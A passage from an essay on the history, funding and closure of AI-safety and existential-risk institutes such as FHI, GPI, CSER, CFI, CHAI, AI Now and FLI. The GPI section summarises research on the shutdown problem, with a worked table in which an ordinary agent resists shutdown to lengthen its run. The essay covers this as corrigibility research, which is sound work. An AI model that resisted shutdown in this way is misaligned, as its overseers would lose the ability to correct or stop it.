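Sandberg ended his report with advice for anyone who wants to start a similar institute. His first lesson was to work on important subjects before they become fashionable, which requires stable funding. He thought a grant's length and freedom from restrictions mattered more than its size. FHI's history supports this view, since its largest grant paid for much less research than it should have.

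He also recommended hiring administrators who are curious about the research and understand its purpose, and finding people elsewhere in the university who can explain each side to the other. He advised against strict requirements for academic credentials. He said a growing institute should replace informal habits with a clearer structure, but admitted that it is hard to do this without becoming slow and rigid.

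Sandberg lists a lack of interest in organisational politics among the things that made FHI what it was, but he also lists its neglect of university politics among its failures. He noticed the tension, and advised successors to shield researchers from the bureaucracy without ignoring it. Somebody else then has to deal with the bureaucracy, and that person needs enough authority to make promises to the host university. At FHI only the director had such authority, and he preferred to spend his time on research.

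One member quoted in the report doubted that anyone could reproduce FHI by copying its structure, because its success depended on rare people and an unusual intellectual culture. That may be true of the research, but the administrative mistakes were quite ordinary, and another institute could avoid them without someone like Bostrom.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute was more conventionally academic. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists published much of their work in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its closing page also lists 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures and a training programme for economists who went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. The institute also published criticism of its own founding ideas. One of its philosophers, David Thorstad, argued that advocates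 of reducing existential risk had made mistakes in their calculations and that the case for an AI "singularity" was weak.

The page lists 22 philosophical papers and reports on the risks of AI and on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own). All date from 2023 or later, so GPI was turning towards AI in its last years.

Its most technical work on AI concerned the shutdown problem. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer running for an hour and doing a job well to running for an hour and doing it badly, and likewise for a day, but would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, the agent will choose its actions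 without regard to how they change its chances of running longer.

Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down or put effort into resisting. A short run is worth 10 and a long run is worth 100. Resisting raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%, but reduces the value of either run by 2.

| Choice | Value of short run | Value of long run | Ordinary agent's average | Average if both lengths always count equally |
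|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Resist | 8 | 98 | 89 | 53 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting makes a long run much more likely. Thornley's agent gives each possible run length a weight that doesn't depend on what the agent does, so resisting would only leave it worse off, and it allows the shutdown. Any fixed weights would have this effect. But if resisting didn't leave the agent worse off, it would have no reason to prefer either choice. Developers would also need a reliable way to train these preferences into a powerful model, which the proof doesn't provide.

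GPI's other main AI topic was how people should treat AI systems. Patrick Butlin of GPI co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have morally important interests soon, and that companies should start to prepare. The lead author, Robert Long, had run FHI's programme on digital minds. Another author, Kyle Fish, went to work on AI welfare at Anthropic. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad of GPI surveyed experts on when digital minds might appear, and Caviola studied how the public might react to them.

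### Why did GPI close?

GPI's closing page gives no reason for the closure, and neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy appears to have given one publicly. The institute had received generous support until fairly late. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) records a first grant of £2.41 million over five years, followed by $3.3 million in 2020 and £2.39 million over four years in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave another £2.07 million for operating costs in February 2023, and later added two more grants together worth £2.4 million. These grants total about $15.3 million at the exchange rates of the time, excluding at least one other grant made in August 2022.

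The four-year grant of 2021 was due to run out in 2025, the year GPI closed. That timing is equally consistent with the funder deciding not to continue, Oxford deciding to stop hosting the institute, or senior staff choosing to leave when the grant ended. The economist Eva Vivalt had also succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. She therefore had a post to return to, but that is not evidence of why the institute closed.

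Comparing FHI with GPI therefore only partly explains what went wrong at FHI. GPI published in journals that philosophers respect and outlasted FHI in the same faculty, which supports the view that FHI's problems were partly specific to FHI. But GPI also closed in less than eight years, despite its good academic reputation.

### What was lost and what moved elsewhere

Much of FHI's work had moved elsewhere before the institute closed. GovAI was already independent, and former staff were working at AI companies, at think tanks and in government. Among those who stayed until near the end, Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure, according to The Guardian, and now works under the name of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company set up in August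 2023. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI.

Oxford still studies the subject. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025) records a grant from Open Philanthropy of £4.25 million over four years to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The grant pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical work that could help governments and others to govern AI. At just over £1 million a year, the programme is far smaller than FHI was at its peak, and its remit is much narrower. It is based in the Oxford Martin School, which first funded FHI, rather than in the Faculty of Philosophy.

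Work that fits no existing programme is harder to place elsewhere. FHI's researchers could spend months on a question before anyone knew whether it mattered, and could ask a philosopher, a computer scientist and a biologist about it in the same afternoon. Sandberg's personal reflections, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), describe how a quick calculation on an office whiteboard would draw in passers-by and sometimes grow into a long collaboration. AI safety no longer needs an institute like this, since companies and governments now pay for it. But a subject as obscure today as AI safety was in 2005 would have more trouble finding a place at Oxford.

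The freeze probably did more harm than the closure. Between 2020 and 2024, FHI could not spend the money it had or replace researchers who left, just as governments and companies were beginning to want its advice. By the time it closed in April 2024, few staff remained. Sandberg thought FHI could have achieved far more, but he was glad it had not outlived its purpose, and he noted that 19 years was a long life for a project that began with three years of funding.

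## How did the surviving institutes change?

Most of the institutes that outlasted FHI and GPI are now quite different from what their founders planned. Cambridge put CSER and CFI into a larger institute and began funding some of their posts through teaching. CHAI changed least. AI Now left New York University, and FLI received a very large sum in cryptocurrency. Both now work mainly to change policy.

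### One institute at Cambridge

In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses CSER, CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). CHIA builds AI systems, while the other two centres mostly study the effects of technology. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, described a student's work on software that helps people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. She hoped the institute would bring together people who develop AI and people who study its effects on society, a goal much like the one CFI's founders had seven years earlier.

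The centres merged their administration much more than their research. At its launch, the Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself an "umbrella structure" under which the three would continue their own work. The three centres still have their own names, directors, researchers and master's courses. But according to the University of Cambridge's job advert *Institute Manager* (2026), one manager handles the budget, recruitment, buildings and communications for all of them. The institute spends about £6 million a year, according to the same advert. One person was both CSER's co-ordinator and the institute's deputy manager on a CSER staff list from Matthew Connelly's time as director.

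CSER and CFI had already worked closely on AI. Some researchers belonged to both, and the two centres jointly run the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. Their joint papers are therefore poor evidence that the new institute has increased collaboration. Joint work between either centre and CHIA would be better evidence.

The institute and the Faculty of Philosophy are separate parts of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. FHI had to send its contracts and grants through a philosophy faculty with too few administrators. The Cambridge centres have their own permanent manager, who answers to the school and is responsible for dealing with the university, though decisions may still be slow.

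Cambridge justified the change by saying that managing new technology requires history, politics and ethics as well as engineering. There was probably a financial reason too. CFI's ten-year grant had less than three years to run, CSER depended on short grants, and three small centres could share one office. The university seems to have chosen the new structure freely, but both older centres needed a more secure institutional base by then.

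### Teaching as a way off soft money

A master's course can bring in fees every year, including after a grant has ended. CFI already had two such courses when CSER started a one-year master's in global risk and resilience in October 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor*, an advert for two lecturers, calls it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The first students were due to graduate in July 2026, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*.

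The advertised salary for those lecturers started at £45,585. If pension contributions and other costs bring this to £60,000, and the centre keeps £10,000 of each student's fees, six students would pay for one lecturer for as long as the course kept attracting that many. Cambridge does not publish the share of fees its centres keep, so the real number of students could be quite different.

The two centres have not got equally far. Cambridge's adverts since 2024 offer permanent jobs at CFI and temporary ones at CSER.

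| Post | Centre | Applications closed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant teaching professor | CFI | September 2024 | One year at first |
| Two assistant professors, global risk | CSER | September 2024 | Four years |
| Director | CSER | November 2024 | One year at first |
| Assistant professor, social science of AI | CFI | February 2025 | Permanent |
| Assistant professor, AI and ethical design | CFI | February 2025 | Permanent |
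| Teaching associate | CSER | April 2025 | Three years |
| Assistant professor, responsible machine learning | CFI and Engineering | July 2025 | Permanent |
| Assistant professor, global risk and resilience | CSER | February 2026 | Three years at first |
| Research associate, evidence in policymaking | CSER | May 2026 | Until July 2029 |

A permanent post at Cambridge lasts until retirement if the lecturer passes a five-year probation. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI* linked the new job to student demand for teaching and supervision. Lucius Caviola, who had studied public attitudes to digital minds at GPI, took the job the year GPI closed. The joint post with the Department of Engineering may matter more for CFI's original purpose. CFI's best-known humanities papers had no machine learning researchers as authors, and the University of Cambridge's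 *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) offered someone in that field a permanent place in both departments.

CSER's lectureships last longer than many research grants, but they are still insecure, because lecturers will have to leave if the course fails or the university declines to renew their contracts. CSER has nevertheless recruited people who already knew it. Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease, had been a research affiliate, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies AI's effects on democratic institutions, had once been on its staff.

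Teaching also takes up time that a grant would have left for research. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate* (2025) divides a CSER post into 80% teaching and 20% administration, with any research expected to happen mostly outside term. Lecturers have more time for research, but they also have to design courses, choose applicants and mark essays. CFI's original grant was meant to support about ten postdoctoral researchers who had no such duties.

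### CSER's directors

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's first executive director, and Catherine Rhodes later held the post. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as interim director before Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant and says that FLI's support had let CSER create a five-year director's post. The project summary also states that CSER could not have recruited a director without FLI. CSER had reason to flatter its funder, but the claim is believable because CSER had no permanent budget for the job.

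Connelly stayed for 18 months, then returned to Columbia in January 2025 as vice dean for AI initiatives. CSER's advert for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered much less security than he had been given. The post was initially for one year and could be held part-time or on loan from another job. It could become permanent only if the new master's course succeeded. The duties included fundraising and helping to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

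S.M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She too had been a CSER affiliate, and had written with its researcher Shahar Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons. She was still director in May 2026, when Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, so Cambridge must have extended her appointment beyond the first year. It has not announced whether the post is now permanent.

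A director with one guaranteed year can hardly plan a research programme. Connelly had enough time to plan one but left early for a better job, so a long contract did not solve the problem either. The two appointments show how much CSER still depended on individual donors and the success of a single course more than ten years after its foundation.

### Is CSER still an AI institute?

CSER does not publish its spending or staff time by subject, so the share of its work that is on AI can only be estimated. By one measure, that share has barely changed. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, which covers the months after September 2019, lists AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, the environment, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. In 2026 Cambridge's description of the master's course named AI as one of four subjects,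 alongside nuclear risks and geopolitics, pandemics, and disasters.

Other evidence suggests that the share has fallen. When CSER told FLI about its 24 publications of 2022, it singled out papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs the joint AI programme, now belongs to CFI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, and CSER lists him as an alumnus. Connelly's main concern was nuclear war, and Amadae works on nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI. Of the first two assistant professors, one specialises in AI and the other in disease.

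The newest projects have moved further from the centre's origins. The Grantham Foundation, an environmental charity, funds a post on environmental and systemic risk. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, funds a programme that helps officials use academic evidence. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), the researcher on this programme would work particularly with local and regional authorities. Marcoci supervises the post, so even the new specialist in AI spends some of his time on other work. Better evidence might help a council prepare for a flood or a pandemic, but its connection with human extinction is fairly remote.

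CSER has therefore probably become less of an AI institute just as AI became a much larger public concern. Cambridge still has CFI and CHIA, which both specialise in AI, and some of CSER's AI work has moved to them. CSER was never only about AI, but its founders wanted to steer academics towards the safe use of powerful technology. The centre has dropped that emphasis and now studies global disasters of any origin, including volcanic eruptions. Researchers chose some of this change because climate change and pandemics can also cause catastrophe. The need to win grants probably explains part of the rest.

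### CFI without Oxford or Leverhulme

CFI opened in October 2016, so its ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust should have ended in October 2026 unless the trust allowed more time to spend the money. The grant averaged £1 million a year, some of it for partner universities. That average is at most a sixth of what the whole institute now spends each year.

Several smaller sources of funding now support CFI. Cambridge pays the permanent lecturers, whose courses bring in fees. In 2022 CFI won €1.9 million from the Mercator Foundation, a German charity, for a project on AI and human values. Jaan Tallinn gave $280,000 to the joint programme with CSER in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*. The university is also inviting philanthropists and companies to help pay for CFI's research, according to its donor page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Cambridge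 has not published accounts that show how much each source provides, so it is unclear whether these sources fully replace the original grant.

The centre was still active in the autumn of 2026, but its leader, Stephen Cave, had also become a co-director of the wider institute while remaining CFI's academic director. In 2025 Cambridge advertised for an executive director to cover for him three days a week for one year, in a post open only to its own staff. The duties again included fundraising. Rachel Adams now has the title of executive director.

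Oxford probably disappeared from CFI's list of partners because its group had lost both its leader, Bostrom, and the institute that housed it, FHI, which closed in April 2024. By that December, Cambridge was describing CFI as a partnership with only Imperial College London and Berkeley. However, the description for a Cambridge job, *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025), still included Oxford in June 2025. The university may have copied an old paragraph. Neither university has publicly explained the change.

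CFI's research has also shifted. Price gave reliably aligning AI with human values as an example of its technical work. The donors' page gives examples such as transparent algorithms, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI and the environment, but does not mention alignment. This suggests that technical alignment is no longer one of CFI's main selling points. Some of that work may continue, since the list is short and the joint programme with CSER still covers AI risk. Giving alignment less prominence was a sensible choice, because companies were by then spending far more on it than CFI could, while relatively few places taught the ethics of AI. CFI still aims to build an interdisciplinary community, though students now make up much of it.

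### CHAI at Berkeley

CHAI has needed less reorganisation, partly because its senior members are professors with university salaries. If a grant ends, CHAI may lose administrators, postdoctoral researchers and support for students, but Stuart Russell keeps his university job. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant roughly twice the size of the first, about $11.4 million over five years, or about $2.3 million a year. That period ended around the start of 2026, so CHAI has since needed either a renewal or other donors.

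The centre's people have become more scattered. Tom Griffiths, the psychologist on the founding team, moved to Princeton in 2018. Anca Dragan, who helped invent assistance games, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024 and kept her position at Berkeley. Pieter Abbeel, another founder, joined Amazon that year. Among former students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Rohin Shah went to DeepMind.

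These moves weakened CHAI but may well have spread its ideas, because a researcher at DeepMind has access to models and computing power that no university can match, and a professor at MIT can train their own students. CHAI did not plan to lose its founders and could not have matched the salaries that companies offered, but each of them decided individually to leave, and no university forced them out.

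CHAI has stayed closer to its original research plan than the other institutes have to theirs. Its 2025 Minecraft experiment and 2026 proofs about repeated games both develop the theory its Berkeley researchers started with. Russell has meanwhile spent more time on public policy, including the new association for safe and ethical AI. CHAI has lost most clearly in scale. Russell had hoped to spend $7 million a year, but CHAI's largest known grant provided about a third of that, while the companies it wanted to influence built much larger safety teams.

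### AI Now leaves New York University

AI Now's founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, no longer run it. In 2021 Whittaker went to advise the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, and in 2022 she became president of the messaging service Signal. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who had also advised the commission, took over AI Now. It left New York University and became an independent policy institute.

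The new leaders changed what AI Now asked governments to do. In 2018, AI Now had proposed algorithmic impact assessments on the assumption that agencies would make better decisions if outsiders could examine their software. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Kak and Myers West warned that audits could let companies look responsible without giving up any power. They wanted companies to be required to show that their products were not harmful, and regulators to use competition law against the few firms that control the data and computing power.

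AI Now turned its attention from individual systems to the companies behind them because, in its newer view, an impact assessment can come too late. Suppose a city is buying a program to help decide who gets housing. If every available program depends on the same two or three companies, the city can't realistically refuse them all.

AI Now was already making political demands before it left the university. In 2019 it called for a ban on basing important decisions on software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Since leaving, it has put more emphasis on its work with unions and campaign groups. In July 2025 it helped to organise a "People's AI Action Plan", supported by more than 90 organisations, as an alternative to the Trump administration's AI plan.

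AI Now's move to independence looks voluntary, since neither side has described a dispute and the new leaders had just seen from the inside how a regulator works. In moving, AI Now gave up one of its founding aims, to be a home for research across a university's departments. An independent group can campaign more freely, but it has no students and no engineering faculty nearby. AI Now's more recent reports rely more on analysis of markets and policy than on new experiments, which fits its current purpose but makes it a less useful comparison for academic centres.

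### FLI's fortune

FLI changed because of a single gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave it coins of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, worth about $665 million at the time, more than 60 times Musk's 2015 gift. FLI probably could not have sold all the coins at that price, because a large sale of such a volatile asset lowers its value, but the sum was still far more than any of the other institutes had received.

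FLI had no paid staff when it ran its first grant programme. After Buterin's gift, it could employ lobbyists, researchers and communications specialists in the United States and Europe. It also continued to make grants, setting up fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in AI safety and giving CSER $1 million two years after the gift. FLI's grants grew, but its campaigns grew faster and became what most people know it for.

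FLI, too, had campaigned before. In 2017, to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell in which tiny armed drones hunt down students. Its relations with AI companies changed more. At Puerto Rico and Asilomar, FLI had brought their leaders together with academics and looked for principles that everyone could accept. Since 2024 it has published an index in which outside experts grade the companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+. Three months later FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several of those companies say they are trying to build.

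FLI has voluntarily given up most of its early role as a host whom both sides could trust. Its leaders turned to public pressure after seeing companies endorse the Asilomar principles and then race each other. Buterin's gift paid for this change and made FLI much less dependent on donors from the AI industry such as Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in the same year he gave to FLI.

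## Did funders and shared convictions narrow the work?

Most of these institutes, like FLI, depended on a few rich donors who already shared their concerns. Donors could shape the field by choosing whom to fund, though there is little sign that they told researchers what to conclude. Some researchers feared that criticism would cost them or their institute a grant.

### Where the money came from

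From 2005 to 2016, according to Sandberg, FHI received about 60% of its income from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Together, these sources gave roughly £4.4 million, or £400,000 a year. These figures seem to leave out competitive research grants, such as the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers won from FLI in 2015.

Open Philanthropy then became FHI's largest funder. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had founded Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It awarded FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI never spent much of the second grant, which was three times the £4.4 million.

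University centres rarely publish their own accounts, so similar shares are hard to work out for the other institutes, but their largest known sources of funding differed widely.

| Institute | Early money | Later money |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School, Amlin, private donors | Open Philanthropy: £14.9m awarded in 2017 and 2018 |
| CSER | Tallinn's seed gift; £1m from FLI, shared with FHI | FLI: $1m (2023); Grantham Foundation; UK Research and Innovation |
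| CHAI | Open Philanthropy: $5.56m (2016) | Open Philanthropy: about $11.4m (2021) |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy: $299,320, then £323,646 | Further grants from Open Philanthropy; FLI: $276,000 |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust: £10m over ten years | Mercator Foundation: €1.9m; university salaries and student fees |
| AI Now | Charitable foundations, Google and Microsoft | Charitable foundations |

CHAI probably relied most heavily on a single funder. From 2021, Open Philanthropy's grant averaged more per year than Larks estimated CHAI was spending, so it could have paid for nearly everything except the professors' salaries.

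Conventional funders also restricted what researchers could do. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could cause a crash like the one in 2008. The work produced a way to score such risks, but Sandberg thought it was not a natural fit for FHI. FHI later passed the work to another Oxford institute.

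Open Philanthropy's money came with far fewer conditions. Sandberg says it left FHI free to expand its research as it thought best, and describes the funder as "aligned with FHI's mission". A funder can safely leave researchers alone if it has picked people who agree with it. Those researchers may feel entirely free even if people with other ideas about the future never get a post.

CFI can be roughly compared with CSER because they shared founders and staff but had very different funders. The Leverhulme Trust had no position on the dangers of AI, and CFI spent its money on research into race, animal minds, medical ethics and robots in film, as well as alignment. A donor concerned only with extinction would have had little reason to pay for some of that. But CFI's founders had planned a broad centre before they won the grant, so its breadth may not be entirely due to the funder.

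### *Democratising Risk*

The most detailed criticism came from inside two of the institutes. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the study of existential risk rested on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which holds that people should explore becoming, or creating, beings with longer and richer lives than ours
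- total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being, whoever enjoys it
- strong longtermism, which holds that the effects of some of our choices on the far future can matter more than their effects on people alive today

Together these beliefs can make a very small reduction in risk look enormously valuable. One cited estimate puts the number of future people at 10^16 even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10 (ten billion) lives, more than the number of people now alive.

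These beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach advanced technology. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology belongs in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp had some evidence that the approach was unrepresentative. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, compared with 24 for one of the few rival frameworks. Cremer and Kemp called this last comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers date from 2002 and 2013, so they had more time to gather citations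 than the rival, which dates from 2018.

Their criticism applies much more to some of the institutes' work than to the rest. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with many different moral views have reason to prevent extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today can also want a machine that won't prevent people from switching it off, or a law that requires companies to report accidents. FHI's work on humanity's long-term potential depends on the three beliefs much more than CHAI's theory and most of GovAI's proposals, which need none of them.

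Cremer and Kemp's best example of narrowing is about policy. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord called AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. *Future Proof* made a similar recommendation to the British government. Yet researchers in the same field often favoured stopping dangerous work in biology. Cremer and Kemp suspected the difference arose because advanced AI, unlike experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian future.

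Cremer and Kemp also considered a more ordinary explanation, that a ban on making viruses more dangerous looks more achievable than a ban on AI because fewer companies and governments stand to profit from that work. The reluctance they described was real in 2021, but some scholars in the network have since called for AI development to stop. Tallinn and Tegmark's FLI asked for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

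They proposed studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Scientists could then estimate the risks without first settling what humanity's potential is, and the public could help decide which risks are worth taking.

### Fear of losing a grant

Cremer called her paper with Kemp "the most emotionally draining paper we have ever written" in a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). They had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether effective altruism donors would stop funding them and their institutes. They acknowledged that the fears about funding might be unfounded. Readers replied that Open Philanthropy was very unlikely to punish an institute with dozens of researchers because two people had criticised its ideas.

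Later events weakly support the readers. FLI gave CSER $1 million in 2023, after Cremer and Kemp had listed FLI's donors in a footnote about the field's wealth. Two CSER researchers included *Democratising Risk* as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which they edited (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). FHI's funding can't be used as a test, because Oxford had already stopped FHI from raising money.

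However, the fear could narrow research even if no funder acted on it. A junior researcher on a two-year contract has good reason to avoid annoying the field's largest donor, and nobody else will know which paper they decided not to write. In 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously published a long critique of the movement, saying they feared for their careers and funding. When readers asked for examples of suppressed work, the group answered that such work is by its nature hard to point to. That is true, but it also means outsiders can't tell how common the problem was.

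### Papers that disagreed with the funder

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published a good deal of dissent while receiving money from Open Philanthropy. Some of the papers it lists question whether anyone can predict effects on the far future, whether reducing extinction risk is unusually good value, and whether theorems about power-seeking AI show what people think they show. The list also includes "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by William MacAskill and GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves, so the disagreement was within the institute.

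David Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) challenged the arithmetic behind the ten billion lives. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think the risk is high. Thorstad showed that, in a simple model, reducing the risk is less valuable when the risk is high, because humanity will probably not survive to enjoy most of its vast future.

Suppose that every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. If people get through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

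v × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v / r

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. The gain is therefore f × r × v / r = f × v. Whatever r is, halving the risk is worth half a century, and removing it is worth only one century.

The result changes if later centuries are much safer than this one. If this century's risk is 20% and a programme halves it, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%.

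| Risk in each later century | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | Half a century |
| 1% | 10 centuries |
| 0.01% | 1,000 centuries |

The longtermist case therefore depends on people living through an unusually dangerous period that will soon end. Some longtermists believe this, partly because they expect a safe and powerful AI to help remove other dangers, but Thorstad thought the evidence was weak. He was challenging the main reason for prioritising existential risk over, for instance, malaria. Open Philanthropy kept funding GPI while such work was appearing.

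In 2023 Open Philanthropy also awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates show investors do not expect transformative AI soon. The contest is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy did not want only agreement. But its questions were about how likely certain AI outcomes were, and a historian or sociologist who thought these were the wrong questions had little reason to enter.

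### A community with its own institutions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) asked how a group comes to agree on which questions matter. They described AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

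Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that reinforce each other: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, take its career advice, and get a job at an AI company where colleagues have read the same books. Later students then read that student's papers. They also pointed to the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant programme, which expanded the community rapidly in 2022 before his exchange went bankrupt.

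Any successful research field works in a similar way, so the description is not in itself a criticism. Climate scientists also share methods, train each other's students and advise governments. The risk is that researchers rely too much on people's reputations within the group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture and proposes that researchers publish enough evidence for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field escaped academia's problems by building its own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

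Sempere's count of "aligned" researchers at CSER is a small example of how funding can narrow the work. A donor who relied on it would have given less to the institute with the widest range of views.

The community is also much less isolated than it was. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking ethics. The 2025 total is far more than these institutes could have written. Concern about catastrophic AI is now common among AI researchers generally, which counts against the view that a few donors sustained an eccentric subject. But the same donors did help to make it respectable. Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp's count.

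Silva's main complaint is that safety researchers did not broaden their idea of harm as the field grew. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The method exaggerates the gap between safety and ethics papers because a language model put each paper in a single category, using a definition of ethics that included discrimination. It would therefore have classed most papers about racial bias as ethics, whoever wrote them.

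The safety policies of AI companies provide better evidence, because nobody had to sort them into categories. Silva reports that most of them set limits for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. The chip company Nvidia and the AI developer Cohere are exceptions. Developers might reasonably deal with discrimination elsewhere, but most of these policies largely cover the dangers that FHI and GovAI had chosen to study.

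### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres were the most hostile critics. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. She then founded the research institute DAIR. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, later co-wrote the opening chapter of the anthology that reprinted *Democratising Risk*.

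In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements share members and ideas, and descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, this ancestry helps explain why people in these movements prize intelligence so highly, hope to create superior beings and pay too little attention to the harm AI does to minorities now.

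Some of this history fits FHI. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and FHI's first large project was on human enhancement. The history fits the other institutes less well. Price came to CSER from the philosophy of physics and time, Rees came from astronomy, and Russell had spent decades in ordinary AI research. Having the same donor as Bostrom is weak evidence that they shared his hopes for humanity.

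In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agreed that the label can help outsiders notice shared assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the world. Brennan objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to settle space or become immortal. Brennan also thought the real dispute was about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever they think about people in the distant future. The article appeared in a magazine that Open Philanthropy helps to fund, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

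An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but few scientists would give up statistics for that reason. A field's origins can help explain what it overlooks, but someone still has to show that it overlooks those things.

Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't rely on history. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a stated purpose. A system meant to do almost anything has no purpose specific enough to test against, so nobody can test it thoroughly, and they concluded that people should build narrower systems. Many safety researchers share the worry about testing and disagree with Gebru and Torres mainly about whether anyone could persuade companies to stop building general systems.

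### Ties to AI companies

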